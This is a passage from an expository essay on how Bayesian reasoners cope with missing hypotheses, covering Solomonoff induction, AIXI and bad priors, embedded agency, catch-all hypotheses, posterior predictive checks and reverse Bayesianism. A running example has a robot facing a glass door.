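Mathematicians say that the mixture dominates μ. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives from this inequality a finite error bound for every computable sequence. If μ takes 1,000 bits to describe, the factor in front is about 10⁻³⁰¹. This factor applies only once, however much data arrives, so over a million observations the penalty averages a thousandth of a bit per observation. By contrast, the robot's two-entry list in effect gave closed glass doors a factor of zero.

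To see why the number of mistakes is limited, suppose the true sequence is the output of a 1,000-bit program, and the reasoner always guesses whichever next bit is more probable. The probability that M gives the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives each bit in turn. Each wrong guess at least halves this product, because the actual bit had a probability of at most one half. But the product can never fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, because the true program alone contributes that much. The reasoner can therefore make at most 1,000 wrong guesses, however long the sequence continues.

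Rathmanner and Hutter give a graded version of this result. The probability that M does not assign to the correct next bit, summed over all time, is at most K × ln 2, or about 693 for a 1,000-bit truth. Solomonoff proved a similar bound for processes that involve chance, and *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls his bound the key justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

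The method can also work in a world that no program describes exactly. Rathmanner and Hutter show that if some computable predictor comes to match such a world, meaning that its total Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth stays finite, then Solomonoff's mixture does too.

### When one mistake is fatal

A thousand bits is only 125 bytes, about the length of one long sentence. For a true hypothesis of that length, the bound still allows up to 1,000 errors and does not restrict when they occur. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that an environment may produce a long, simple sequence and then suddenly switch to something complex.

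A tighter bound applies to the errors that remain after some data have been seen. It depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the truth to somebody who already has the data. Suppose a sequence repeats one picture that takes a million bits to describe. The original bound allows about a million errors, but after the first copy of the picture only a handful more are possible. Experience helps this much only if it contains the information needed for the future, and seeing a thousand ordinary doors provides little information about the first glass one.

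A longer list of hypotheses can include the right one without changing what the robot does, as a simplified version of the doorway shows. Suppose "open" and "closed and reflective" start with equal weights, and "closed and glass" takes ten more bits to describe, so its weight is 1/1,024 of either. After three clear readings, the glass hypothesis has a probability of about 0.001, and the total probability that the door is closed is about 0.0023. The expected utility of driving on is still about +0.76, so the robot drives on and hits the glass, as before.

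After hitting the door, the robot knows that it was closed, and the probability of glass jumps to about 0.42. The original robot could only have concluded that its sensor had failed three times in a row. A complete list of hypotheses therefore lets a reasoner learn from the accident but does not necessarily prevent it.

The bound counts all mistakes equally and assumes that the reasoner survives them. That assumption holds for a forecaster who can mispredict one bit and move on to the next, but it fails for a robot that breaks at the first collision.

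### AIXI and the choice of language

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor to an agent called AIXI. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments, which are programs that take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards. AIXI drops the environments that its experience has contradicted and reweights those that involve chance. It then works out how much reward each possible policy would earn in each remaining environment, and follows the policy with the best weighted average. Before any experience, that average is:

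V(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V_ν(π)

Here π is a policy, ν is an environment, and V_ν(π) is the expected discounted reward from following π in ν. Unlike a Markov decision process, this framework allows what happens next to depend on the whole history, and it does not start from a fixed set of states.

The weights depend on the programming language or, equivalently, the choice of universal machine. This has a limited effect on prediction. A program in one language will run in another with a translator in front, so changing the language lengthens any program by at most the length of the translator. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, conclude that the number of possible errors also changes only by a constant.

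The constant can still change a single decision, and the evidence does not determine which language is right. In the simplified doorway, if glass takes six extra bits to describe in the chosen language, the expected utility of driving on is about −0.69 and the robot waits. If it takes seven, the expected utility is about +0.08 and the robot drives into the door.

Leike and Hutter proved that a bad choice of language can do unlimited harm to AIXI's performance. For any computable policy, such as "always wait at doors", they construct a "dogmatic" prior. It gives half its weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after a single departure. Nothing the agent sees while it waits can lower the probability of this environment, because it makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture for an agent that waits. So the agent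 keeps waiting as long as it expects waiting to earn more than some small amount ε, and it never discovers that the doors are safe.

The language behind this prior can be similar to an ordinary one. With ε at 0.01, translating any ordinary program into it adds at most seven bits. Switching to this language might cause a predictor to make about seven more errors, but it might keep AIXI from ever going through a door.

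Leike and Hutter call such languages unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest giving the reasoner all existing scientific knowledge as its first observations, after which the choice of language should hardly affect predictions. This is a good answer for a predictor, which observes the next bit whatever it guesses. But an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, so more data of the same kind may never correct its expectation that other actions would turn out badly.

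More exploration would fix this dogmatism, but it brings back the problem of fatal mistakes. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents that are certain to approach the best possible behaviour in any environment they face. Unless the environment offers near-maximal rewards forever, such an agent must keep trying everything, so every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible to bring about. Having a complete list of hypotheses does not enable an agent to know which experiments are safe.

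### A reasoner inside its own world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. But a real robot is part of the building it models, so a falling door can crush its computer. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call this situation embedded agency.

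AIXI's hypotheses are, roughly, computable environments, but no program can compute AIXI's own choices. The list therefore leaves out any world in which a second AIXI is embedded.

Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct repair, applying Solomonoff's mixture to the agent's own actions as well as its observations. They proved that this version can fail in a very simple environment, where the reward always equals the last action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the full run of correct rewards shrinks towards zero. But the proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever choose them. Rescaling the mixture so that its probabilities add up to 1 allows the agent to learn any deterministic environment.

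A learning problem is realizable if the process that produces the data is one of the hypotheses with positive prior probability. Otherwise, the model is misspecified. A related condition in game theory, the "grain of truth", requires each player's prior to assign positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that in repeated games, Bayesian players who meet this condition end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

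The condition is hard to meet because each player's best strategy depends on predictions about the other players, who are also making predictions. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. If each player runs the other's program to find out its move, neither program finishes. For decades, theorists could meet the condition only for small classes of strategies, and several proved that meeting it for larger classes was impossible under certain assumptions.

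*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a general solution. Its class of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best responses of Bayesian players whose beliefs range over the class. The construction depends on a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose a program uses the oracle to predict which of two outputs it is more likely to give, and then gives the other one. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle chooses its answer at random with equal chances. Both outputs are then equally likely, which is consistent with either answer.

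The players in this construction learn to predict one another. In a known repeated game, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. If the game is unknown, players can still approach equilibrium by repeatedly drawing an environment at random from their current beliefs and acting for a while as if that environment were the real one.

Some reflective oracles are "limit computable". *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), the earlier version of this work, explains that you can stop such a calculation at any time and get a preliminary answer. But nobody can tell how close that answer is to the final one. Wyeth and colleagues also admit that the assumption that all players consult the same oracle is hard to justify, although they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

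*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same device for agents that treat themselves as part of the world. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. The class of hypotheses includes all computable universes and satisfies the grain of truth condition, so several such agents can form consistent predictions of each other.

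These results weaken the claim that a reasoner could never, even in principle, have its own world on its list, but they do not make the list fit inside a real machine. A robot's memory is only one part of the building, so it has fewer possible states than the whole building and cannot record every detail of it. The rules that govern the building might be short enough to store, but the robot would still need time and memory to work out what they imply. Wyeth and Hutter describe the need for unbounded computation as a serious limitation, and the main one, of the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles.

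Other researchers accept that the truth may be missing from the list of hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism, for example, uses sets of probability distributions to get guarantees without a complete hypothesis.

### What a finite reasoner can use

The defence refutes the charge that Bayesian reasoning must give some real possibility a probability of zero. If the world is computable, Solomonoff's prior leaves out nothing that could be true of it. But no machine can calculate that prior. To find M(x), a machine would have to determine which programs eventually produce x, and there is no general way to tell a program that is slow to produce x from one that never will. A computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each one's weight when x appears. The total would rise towards M(x), but nobody could say how much was still missing.

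Practical versions therefore shorten the list. One of the most efficient, context tree weighting, considers only rules that predict the next bit from a limited number of preceding bits. With a limit of five, there are already 458,330 ways to choose which combinations of recent bits matter, and the algorithm averages over all of them exactly. But none of these rules can capture a sequence in which every tenth bit is a 1 and the rest are 0s, because the last five bits can all be 0 whether the next bit is a 0 or a 1. That simple pattern is an unknown unknown for the model, and the guarantee for computable sequences no longer covers it.

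Rathmanner and Hutter answer that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can carry it out. Perfect play in chess would require searching every possible continuation, which is infeasible, but programs that search a small part of the tree beat the best human players. They add that approximations to Solomonoff's method have worked well in data compression and in sorting languages and genomes into family trees. These successes are good evidence that the ideal can guide design. The chess comparison answers the critics less well, because a chess program's designers can say exactly which moves the search skipped, while Savage's picnic planner could not say what the plan had left out.

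They also give a rule for adding to a short list of hypotheses. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis H, the reasoner gives it the weight 2^(−K(H)) and then applies the old evidence as if H had been on the list from the start. This stops people from gaining much by tailoring a complicated hypothesis to data they have already seen. No program can calculate K(H) in general, so a finite reasoner can only estimate it, but the shortest description of H found so far gives an upper limit.

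The rule applies only after someone has proposed H. Until then, the robot at the door must act on the programs it has, without knowing how much weight belongs to the others. It could treat that weight as zero, as its first model did, or set some probability aside for hypotheses nobody has written down.

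## Second defence: reserving probability for "something else"

A reasoner who cannot list every hypothesis can add an entry, "none of the above", and give it some of the probability. Philosophers call this the catch-all hypothesis. It completes any list, since either one of the listed hypotheses is true or none is. The robot at the doorway would have three entries, "open", "closed" and "other", and a closed glass door would fall under "other" instead of having no place in the model.

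This defence needs far less computation than a list of all programs. But nobody can say what to expect if the catch-all is true, so the catch-all has no clear likelihood.

### Completing the list

Savage himself proposed the idea in a discussion among statisticians first published in 1962 and reprinted as Barnard's *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). George Barnard objected that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Savage agreed, but replied that anyone can complete the list by adding "something else". His example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Every possible answer seems to be a temperature, but californium might have no melting point, because it might turn straight from a solid into a gas or behave like glass. A scientist can still work out a probability for each temperature, assuming there is a melting point, and reserve some probability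 in case there isn't.

Savage thought the probability of "something else" was usually "definitely very small". But according to Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, the philosopher Abner Shimony argued in 1970 that science is difficult and frustrating, so hypotheses already proposed should get fairly low priors and the catch-all a fairly high one. The history of science supports this, since the theory that eventually succeeded was often one nobody had thought of when scientists were choosing between its rivals. Shimony also wanted new ideas to have a fair chance, so he thought any seriously proposed hypothesis should start with enough probability that an investigation could lead people to accept it. His *Vindication* calls this the tempering condition.

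To give a newly proposed hypothesis some probability, we can "shave off" part of the catch-all's probability, an approach that the philosopher John Earman discussed in 1992 and that Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) describe in *New theory about old evidence*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease. Doctors add it to the possible causes of a patient's symptoms, and the catch-all shrinks to the causes that are still unknown. Earman worried that each new theory would have less probability to draw on than the last, until a new theory had little chance of success. He also doubted that the approach could describe scientific revolutions, which introduce radically new theories.

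### The missing likelihood

Planetary astronomy shows why a reserve is sensible but hard to use. By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated that the pull of an unseen planet could explain the difference, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to the position he had given.

Mercury posed a similar problem. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than the pull of the other planets can explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time close to the Sun, but astronomers searched for decades without finding a planet there. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity, a new theory of gravity, accounts for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

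A careful astronomer in 1860 might have listed "the observations are wrong", "an unseen body is pulling on Mercury" and "something else". The success with Uranus was a good reason to favour the unseen body, but "something else" was true. To update on the evidence, the astronomer would have needed the probability of a 43-arcsecond excess given "something else". General relativity, one of the hypotheses in the catch-all, makes this excess practically certain. Other theories that nobody had thought of would have predicted no excess, or one twice as large. The catch-all's likelihood is an average over all these theories, weighted by how plausible each is, and nobody in 1860 could have listed them.

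Barnard made the same objection with a simpler example, asking for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Salmon called the catch-all's likelihood "totally intractable" because estimating it would mean guessing the future history of science.

This gap leaves a term missing from the denominator of Bayes' rule, so no hypothesis on the list has a definite posterior. Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian in the 1962 discussion, was content to give the unlisted hypotheses a probability of ε, the usual symbol for a small quantity, and to treat his results as conditional on the listed hypotheses, which share the other 1 − ε. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1 and that the choice of letter had "an emotional significance."

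### Comparing only what is on the list

Salmon avoids the problem by comparing two listed theories with each other. When he divides one posterior by the other, the bottom line of Bayes' rule cancels out:

P(T₁ | E) ÷ P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) × P(E | T₁)] ÷ [P(T₂) × P(E | T₂)]

Here T₁ and T₂ are the theories and E is the evidence. The catch-all does not appear.

The "open-minded Bayesianism" of Wenmackers and Romeijn develops this into a set of rules, including one for adding a new theory. They give the catch-all a prior above zero but refuse to say how large it is. In the "vocal" version, symbols stand in for the missing numbers, with τ for the catch-all's prior and x(E) for its likelihood. The probability of the evidence is then:

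P(E) = (1 − τ) × Σ P(Hᵢ | list) × P(E | Hᵢ) + τ × x(E)

The sum runs over the listed hypotheses Hᵢ, and P(Hᵢ | list) is the prior each would have if the list were complete. In the "silent" version, every probability is conditional on the truth being on the list, so the symbols are unnecessary. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend the silent version for ordinary work and the vocal version when somebody proposes a new theory.

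In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions, and 20% if it does not. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If she started with equal priors, the odds are now more than three million to one that the kitchen is careless.

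But 0.00032 is also very low, so she may suspect that the test strips are contaminated, which would have made five positive results certain. She takes a prior for this new hypothesis out of the catch-all and, as under Rathmanner and Hutter's rule, updates that prior on the five old results. If all three hypotheses have equal priors, contaminated strips are now 1 ÷ 0.00032, or 3,125, times as probable as a careless kitchen. The odds between the two original hypotheses stay the same.

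This rule also helps with a puzzle that LessWrong's *problem of old evidence* illustrates with Mercury. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity appeared in 1915, so they already gave it a probability of 1, and updating on it could not change anything. Yet the anomaly seems to support general relativity. The vocal version lets the old observations count in the theory's favour, just as the five test results did for contaminated strips.

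Letting old evidence count in this way has a drawback. Under standard conditions, a Bayesian whose list of hypotheses includes the truth will eventually make the same predictions as the true hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the open-minded version loses this guarantee, since people could keep proposing false hypotheses that fit the existing data too closely. The paper offers a "forward-looking" version that restores a form of the guarantee by preventing past data from counting for or against new hypotheses. But under that version, Mercury's 43 arcseconds could not have counted in favour of general relativity.

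Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their method tells people what to believe only on the temporary assumption that the truth is on the list. This may be enough for choosing between theories, but not for choosing an action. Suppose the robot knows only that "open" is 729 times as probable as "closed". If the two entries share all the probability, driving on has an expected utility of +0.86. If they share 99% of it, and driving on would cause a collision in the remaining 1%, the expected utility is about −0.15 and the robot should wait. Barnard observed that comparisons of likelihood cannot give the odds on a hypothesis "as against the rest of the universe", which are the odds the robot needs.

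### Putting a number on doubt

Starkman, Trotta and Vaudrevange (2008), in *Introducing doubt in Bayesian model comparison*, try to supply the missing number. They are physicists, and they cite Mercury's orbit as a case where a poor fit pointed to new physics before anyone had an alternative. They add an unknown model, X, to the known models M₁, M₂ and so on, and define "doubt" as its posterior probability:

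D = P(X | data) = 1 ÷ [1 + Σ P(data | Mᵢ) × P(Mᵢ) ÷ (P(data | X) × P(X))]

This is Bayes' rule in a different arrangement, and it still needs P(data | X). Their idea is that people can know how well a good model should fit without knowing what the model is. Suppose there are n measurements with normally distributed errors, and the model has k adjustable numbers. A correct model will still miss the data slightly because of those errors. Its total misfit, which statisticians write as χ², will average about n − k. Starkman and colleagues use this to estimate:

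ln P(data | X) = −χ²/2 − (k/2) × ln n

The last term is a penalty for adjustable numbers, which make a good fit easier to achieve. For χ², they use a value somewhat larger than the average, because a correct model will by chance fit worse than average about half the time. They set this value by simulation, so that doubt about a correct model rises in no more than a chosen share of cases, such as 1%.

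To test the method, they generated data from a sloping line but gave the analysis only one model, in which the measurements scatter around a constant value. The prior doubt was one in 100,000. With five or more measurements, all 1,000 simulated runs ended with a doubt of practically 1.

When the known models have equal priors, the formula increases any nonzero prior doubt whenever P(data | X) is greater than the average for the known models. People who disagree about how much probability to reserve can therefore still agree on whether the evidence should increase it.

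In *Should we doubt the cosmological constant?* (2010), March, Starkman and colleagues applied a version of the method to dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. They compared the standard model, in which dark energy is a cosmological constant, with three known alternatives and an unknown model. With the data then available, doubt rose from 1% to about 6%, even though they had given the unknown model the best fit they could. The probability of the standard model also rose, from 25% to just over 50%, because both gained probability from the three alternatives. They concluded that there was little room for a better model.

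But to work out how well an unknown model could fit, they had to decide what kind of model it might be. They assumed it would change how dark energy behaves over time and leave the rest of standard cosmology unchanged. An astronomer in 1860 who similarly assumed that any unknown explanation must obey Newton's law of gravity would have ruled out the correct one.

### The doorway with a third entry

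The robot can be given a catch-all hypothesis, "other", with a prior of 0.02, leaving 0.49 each for "open" and "closed". The designers have no idea what "other" might be, so they have it predict every sensor reading with probability 0.5. This makes all sequences of a given length equally likely under "other". Three readings can come out in eight ways, each with probability 0.5³, or one-eighth.

The door is closed and made of glass, so "other" is true. After three clear lidar readings, the products of prior and likelihood are:

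- open: 0.49 × 0.9³ = 0.35721
- closed: 0.49 × 0.1³ = 0.00049
- other: 0.02 × 0.5³ = 0.0025

Dividing each figure by the total of 0.3602 gives "other" a probability of about 0.007, roughly a third of what it had before. The probability of "other", the true hypothesis, falls because the glass looks like an open door to the robot, and "open" predicts that observation much better than "other" does. Even if the robot treats "other" as a certain collision, driving on has an expected utility of about +0.16, so the robot drives on and hits the glass.

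The result depends on the assumed 0.5. If the probability of each clear reading under "other" had been 0.9, as it is for a glass door, the probability of "other" would have ended up at about 0.04 and the robot would have waited. But, as with the wider range of sensor quality, only designers who were already thinking of glass would have chosen 0.9.

Suppose the robot also has sonar, which finds obstacles by emitting sound and detecting the echo. Sound bounces off glass. The probability of an echo is 0.05 if the door is open, 0.95 if it is closed, and again 0.5 under "other". The robot takes three sonar readings and gets an echo each time.

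| Hypothesis | Prior | After three clear lidar readings | After three sonar echoes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.49 | 0.992 | 0.06 |
| Closed | 0.49 | 0.001 | 0.54 |
| Other | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.40 |

Neither "open" nor "closed" fits all six readings, because the lidar readings point to an open door and the sonar readings to a closed one. The probability of all six readings is about 0.00009 under "open" and 0.00086 under "closed". Under "other" it is 0.5⁶, or about 0.016, which is 18 times the figure for "closed". Without the catch-all, the robot would be 90% sure that the door was an ordinary closed one and that its lidar had made three errors in a row.

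In this case the sonar prevents the crash, since the robot would wait with or without "other" on its list. Including "other" helps by showing that the model may be wrong, which is a good reason to call an engineer. If the engineer suggests "closed glass" and gives it half of the 0.02 originally reserved for "other", the method of Wenmackers and Romeijn raises the probability of "closed glass" to about 0.91. The probability of "other" falls to about 0.02, and "closed" remains about nine times as probable as "open".

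A catch-all therefore gains probability when the evidence conflicts with every listed hypothesis, but not when the unknown looks like something familiar. Salmon describes such a conflict in nineteenth-century optics. In 1831 the physicist David Brewster drew attention to dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases. Neither of the two available theories of light, wave and particle, could explain them. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong. The lines turned out to be closely connected with the structure of atoms and helped to overthrow classical physics.

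Starkman and colleagues acknowledge that doubt will not grow if the true model has much the same observable consequences as a known one. They suggest that the known model then accurately describes the data so far. That may be enough for a scientist who wants to summarise observations, but it would not stop a robot from driving into glass.

### A model of the rest of the universe

Meaningness accepts that lumping unforeseen outcomes together as "something else happens" is sensible. But Chapman objects that this category is "a probabilistic model of the entire rest of the universe". A footnote gives the extreme example of gamma rays from a supernova stopping someone from crossing a river. An accurate probability for "other" would have to account for that as well as everything more ordinary.

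This is a strong objection to treating the robot's 0.40 as a measurement. "Other" covers glass, mirrors, curtains and broken sensors, and neither 0.02 nor 0.5 came from studying any of them. The posterior probability of "other" would have been about 0.14 with a prior of 0.005, and about 0.74 with a prior of 0.08. Evidence about how often surprises occur might narrow that range, but it would not establish what "other" predicts.

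The objection is weaker against using the catch-all as an alarm. The listed hypotheses fitted the six readings so badly that "other" would have gained probability even if its likelihood had been 30 times lower. A crude model of everything else can therefore be good enough to show that something is wrong.

A catch-all also works much better when the listed hypotheses have realistic priors, as Chapman's own example of the telescope that reports green cheese on the Moon shows. The light closely matched an entry in the software's database, so adding a vague "something else" would have made little difference if the software gave cheese the same prior as moon rock. Suppose instead that it gave lunar cheese a prior of one in a billion and "something else" one in a thousand. Even if "something else" made the observed light 100,000 times less probable than cheese did, it would still be ten times as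 probable as cheese.

Even a well-founded alarm is not enough for a machine to decide what to do, because "other" has neither a definite likelihood nor a definite outcome. A robot can push through a curtain but not through glass, and "other" could be either. Uber's self-driving test car classified some of the objects it detected as "other", but it could not predict where an object was going from that label alone.

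## Third defence: changing the model when the world surprises it

A third defence of probabilistic modelling is that nobody needs a complete list of possibilities, or a probability for whatever the list leaves out. On this view, probability governs reasoning inside a model, while people, or programs that oversee the model, watch for signs that it is wrong and change it when they find them. For example, when the robot's lidar and sonar disagree and an engineer suggests a glass door, the better model comes from the engineer's suggestion rather than from Bayes' rule.

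This requires far less than a list of all programs, and it is close to how many applied statisticians work. They have good methods for discovering that a model is wrong before anyone knows which model is right. Finding a general rule for carrying beliefs from the old model to the new one has proved harder.

### Comparing real data with simulated data

The statisticians Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, recommend a method called the posterior predictive check. If a model is a good account of how the data arose, then data simulated from it should look like the real data. The check has four steps:

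1. Work out the posterior from the real data in the usual way.
2. Pick a hypothesis at random, using the posterior probabilities, and simulate a data set of the same size from it. Repeat this many times.
3. Choose a summary of the data, T, that will be large if the model is wrong in a way that matters.
4. Find the share of simulated data sets in which T is at least as large as in the real data.

If y is the real data and yʳᵉᵖ is a simulated set, this share estimates P(T(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(y) | y). A tiny share means the model would hardly ever produce data like the real data.

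After three clear lidar readings and three sonar echoes, the robot with only "open" and "closed" on its list is about 90% sure that the door is closed. Suppose we pair each lidar reading with a sonar reading and count the pairs in which the sensors disagree, calling this number T. If the door is closed, a pair disagrees with probability 0.14, because either the lidar misses the door and the sonar detects it (0.1 × 0.95) or the reverse happens (0.9 × 0.05). The probability is also 0.14 if the door is open. In the real data all three pairs disagree, which happens in only 0.14³ of the simulated sets, or about one in 364.

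The catch-all hypothesis also raised an alarm at this point, but only after the designers had invented a prior and a likelihood for "other", which the check doesn't need. The check does need a good choice of T. If the engineer had counted clear lidar readings instead of disagreements, about 7% of the simulated sets would have matched the real data, which few people would find alarming. Statisticians disagree about whether these checks are sensitive enough in general, since they test the model on the same data used to compute the posterior.

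### Why a check is not an update

Gelman and Shalizi describe the ideal Bayesian reasoner as an agent working for a scientist. The agent has a fixed list of hypotheses and learns only by Bayes' rule, so it is certain that one of them is exactly true, a certainty the scientist doesn't share. When the data fit every hypothesis badly, even three times in a row, the agent treats the mismatch as bad luck and can only move probability towards whichever hypothesis fits least badly.

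The figure of one in 364 is an ordinary probability calculated inside the model, but treating it as a reason to doubt the whole list goes beyond Bayes' rule.

Some Bayesians think nobody should take this step. The statistician Mark Schervish wrote in 1995 that "pure significance tests have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". Such tests compare a model with the data without a rival model. He argued that anyone willing to consider a hypothesis outside the list should add it and recalculate the posterior. That is good advice once somebody has a hypothesis to add. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody could list all the distributions that might be correct, and that a check can show when to start looking for another one.

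Their examples come from political science. In a study of income and voting, their model allowed some American states to lean more Republican than others, but assumed that income had the same effect in every state. Graphs showed that the fitted curves matched the survey results poorly, so they let the effect vary by state. They then found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election the larger model failed too, especially at estimating voting by ethnic group, and they extended it again.

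Gelman had a similar experience with redistricting, the redrawing of electoral boundaries. In the usual model, redistricting shifts the balance between the parties by a constant amount. But a graph showed that redistricting mainly reduced existing bias, whichever party had benefited from it.

In both studies, any statistician could have named the missing possibility, and the graph gave a clue about what to add. But a check can reveal that something is missing long before anyone knows what it is. Gelman and Shalizi point out that by the early twentieth century, physicists could tell from Mercury's orbit, among other things, that Newtonian physics had serious problems, though they did not yet have relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

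Not every failed check calls for a new model. Gelman and Shalizi assume that all models in social science are false, so with enough data any of them will fail some test. They use checks to find the errors that would spoil the conclusions they care about. One commentator in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls this approach "falsificationist Bayesianism", after Karl Popper's view that science advances when scientists try to refute their own theories.

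### Building the small world before calculating

Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, gives a philosophical version of this defence. A reasoner facing a decision first builds a small world, in Savage's sense, and then uses probabilities and utilities to decide what to do in it. If the small world turns out to be a poor one, the reasoner builds another.

Greco argues that everyone needs the building stage, whether or not they use probabilities, and illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb, which is also on the wagon, will come with it. The designers then build a robot that deduces all the consequences of its actions, and it is still proving theorems about the wagon's wheels when the bomb goes off. A third robot, designed to ignore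 irrelevant consequences, runs out of time while listing thousands of things to ignore. All three robots reason with yes-or-no beliefs rather than probabilities, so giving up probability does not avoid the problem.

Greco argues that being ready to rebuild the small world is a better form of open-mindedness than reserving some probability for "something else". A poker player's model includes the 52 standard cards and leaves out the "countess of clovers". A catch-all would cover strange cards, but the model would still treat it as certain that a player who calls a bet with the better hand comes out ahead. In reality, an angry loser might shoot the winner. To allow for every such outcome, the model would need states so detailed that it would no longer be a small world.

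This defence concedes a good deal to the critics. Chapman denied that probability is a complete theory of rationality, and on Greco's account it isn't one, because we have to choose a small world before we can assign any probabilities. Greco also admits that the building stage is "not, as yet, remotely well understood". Nobody has a general account of which possibilities to include, or of when to stop trusting a small world and build another. The robot's designers can learn from Greco's account that they left out glass doors at the building stage, but not how they could have thought to include them.

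### Keeping the old odds

When a reasoner thinks of a possibility that was missing from their list, philosophers and economists call it "awareness growth". Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the reasoner should believe afterwards.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this case, which they named reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that both had some probability before, their relative odds should stay the same:

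P⁺(A) ÷ P⁺(B) = P(A) ÷ P(B)

Here P is the reasoner's probability before the list grows and P⁺ the probability afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson explain that the rule is appealing because it resembles ordinary learning. When evidence eliminates some entries on a list and has no other bearing on the rest, Bayes' rule keeps the relative odds of the remaining entries unchanged. Reverse Bayesianism likewise keeps the relative odds of the existing entries unchanged when new ones are added.

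At the doorway, the engineer adds "glass" with a prior of 0.02, and "open" and "closed" shrink equally, from 0.5 to 0.49. With a glass door, the probability of a clear lidar reading is 0.9 and the probability of a sonar echo is 0.95. The products of prior and likelihood for the six earlier readings are:

- open: 0.49 × 0.9³ × 0.05³ = 0.000045
- closed: 0.49 × 0.1³ × 0.95³ = 0.00042
- glass: 0.02 × 0.9³ × 0.95³ = 0.0125

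"Glass" now has a probability of about 0.96. "Closed" is still 9.4 times as probable as "open", as it was before anyone mentioned glass.

Reverse Bayesianism fixes the odds between the old entries but does not determine how much probability the new one should get. If "glass" had a prior of 0.002, the same readings would raise its probability to about 0.73. The robot would wait in either case, but if its options were more evenly matched, the decision could depend on that prior.

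### When the discovery is itself evidence

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails whenever the new possibility is relevant to the old ones. Nineteenth-century physicists could already ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. When they learned of Einstein's special theory of relativity, they changed the relative odds they gave the two answers.

A domestic example works the same way. Someone's partner claims to be working late but turns up that evening at the house of the person's best friend. The person concludes that the two are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair should now become less probable relative to their being just good friends, even though the person had already thought of both possibilities.

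The robot can run into this too. Suppose the engineer suggests a low trolley beside the doorway instead of glass. The trolley would be out of the lidar's view and would return sonar echoes whether the door is open or closed. If it is there, the probability of an echo is 0.95 even with the door open. The probability that it is there is set at 0.02, whatever the state of the door. The six readings now favour "open" by about 15 to 1, whereas before they favoured "closed" by 9.4 to 1. Keeping the old odds would be a serious mistake, because the trolley could have produced the echoes they were based on.

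One reply is that the robot should return to the odds it had before any readings, 1 to 1, and then go through the readings again with the trolley in the model. That gives the right answer here. Steele and Stefánsson consider a more general reply, in which awareness growth leaves the odds unchanged and separate learning then changes them. They reject it as artificial because they see nothing to prompt the extra learning. This objection seems too strong in the robot's case, since it can learn from its stored readings, but people often can't separate their evidence from their starting opinions.

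In some cases there is no old evidence to go back to. The philosopher Anna Mahtani imagines someone who is about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. This person gives "heads" and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each, then realises that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the back. If a fifth of them do, the sensible probabilities are 0.5 for heads, 0.4 for the lion and 0.1 for Stonehenge. Reverse Bayesianism would take the 0.1 equally from heads and the lion, leaving 0.45 for each, but a new design on the back of a fair coin doesn't make heads less likely.

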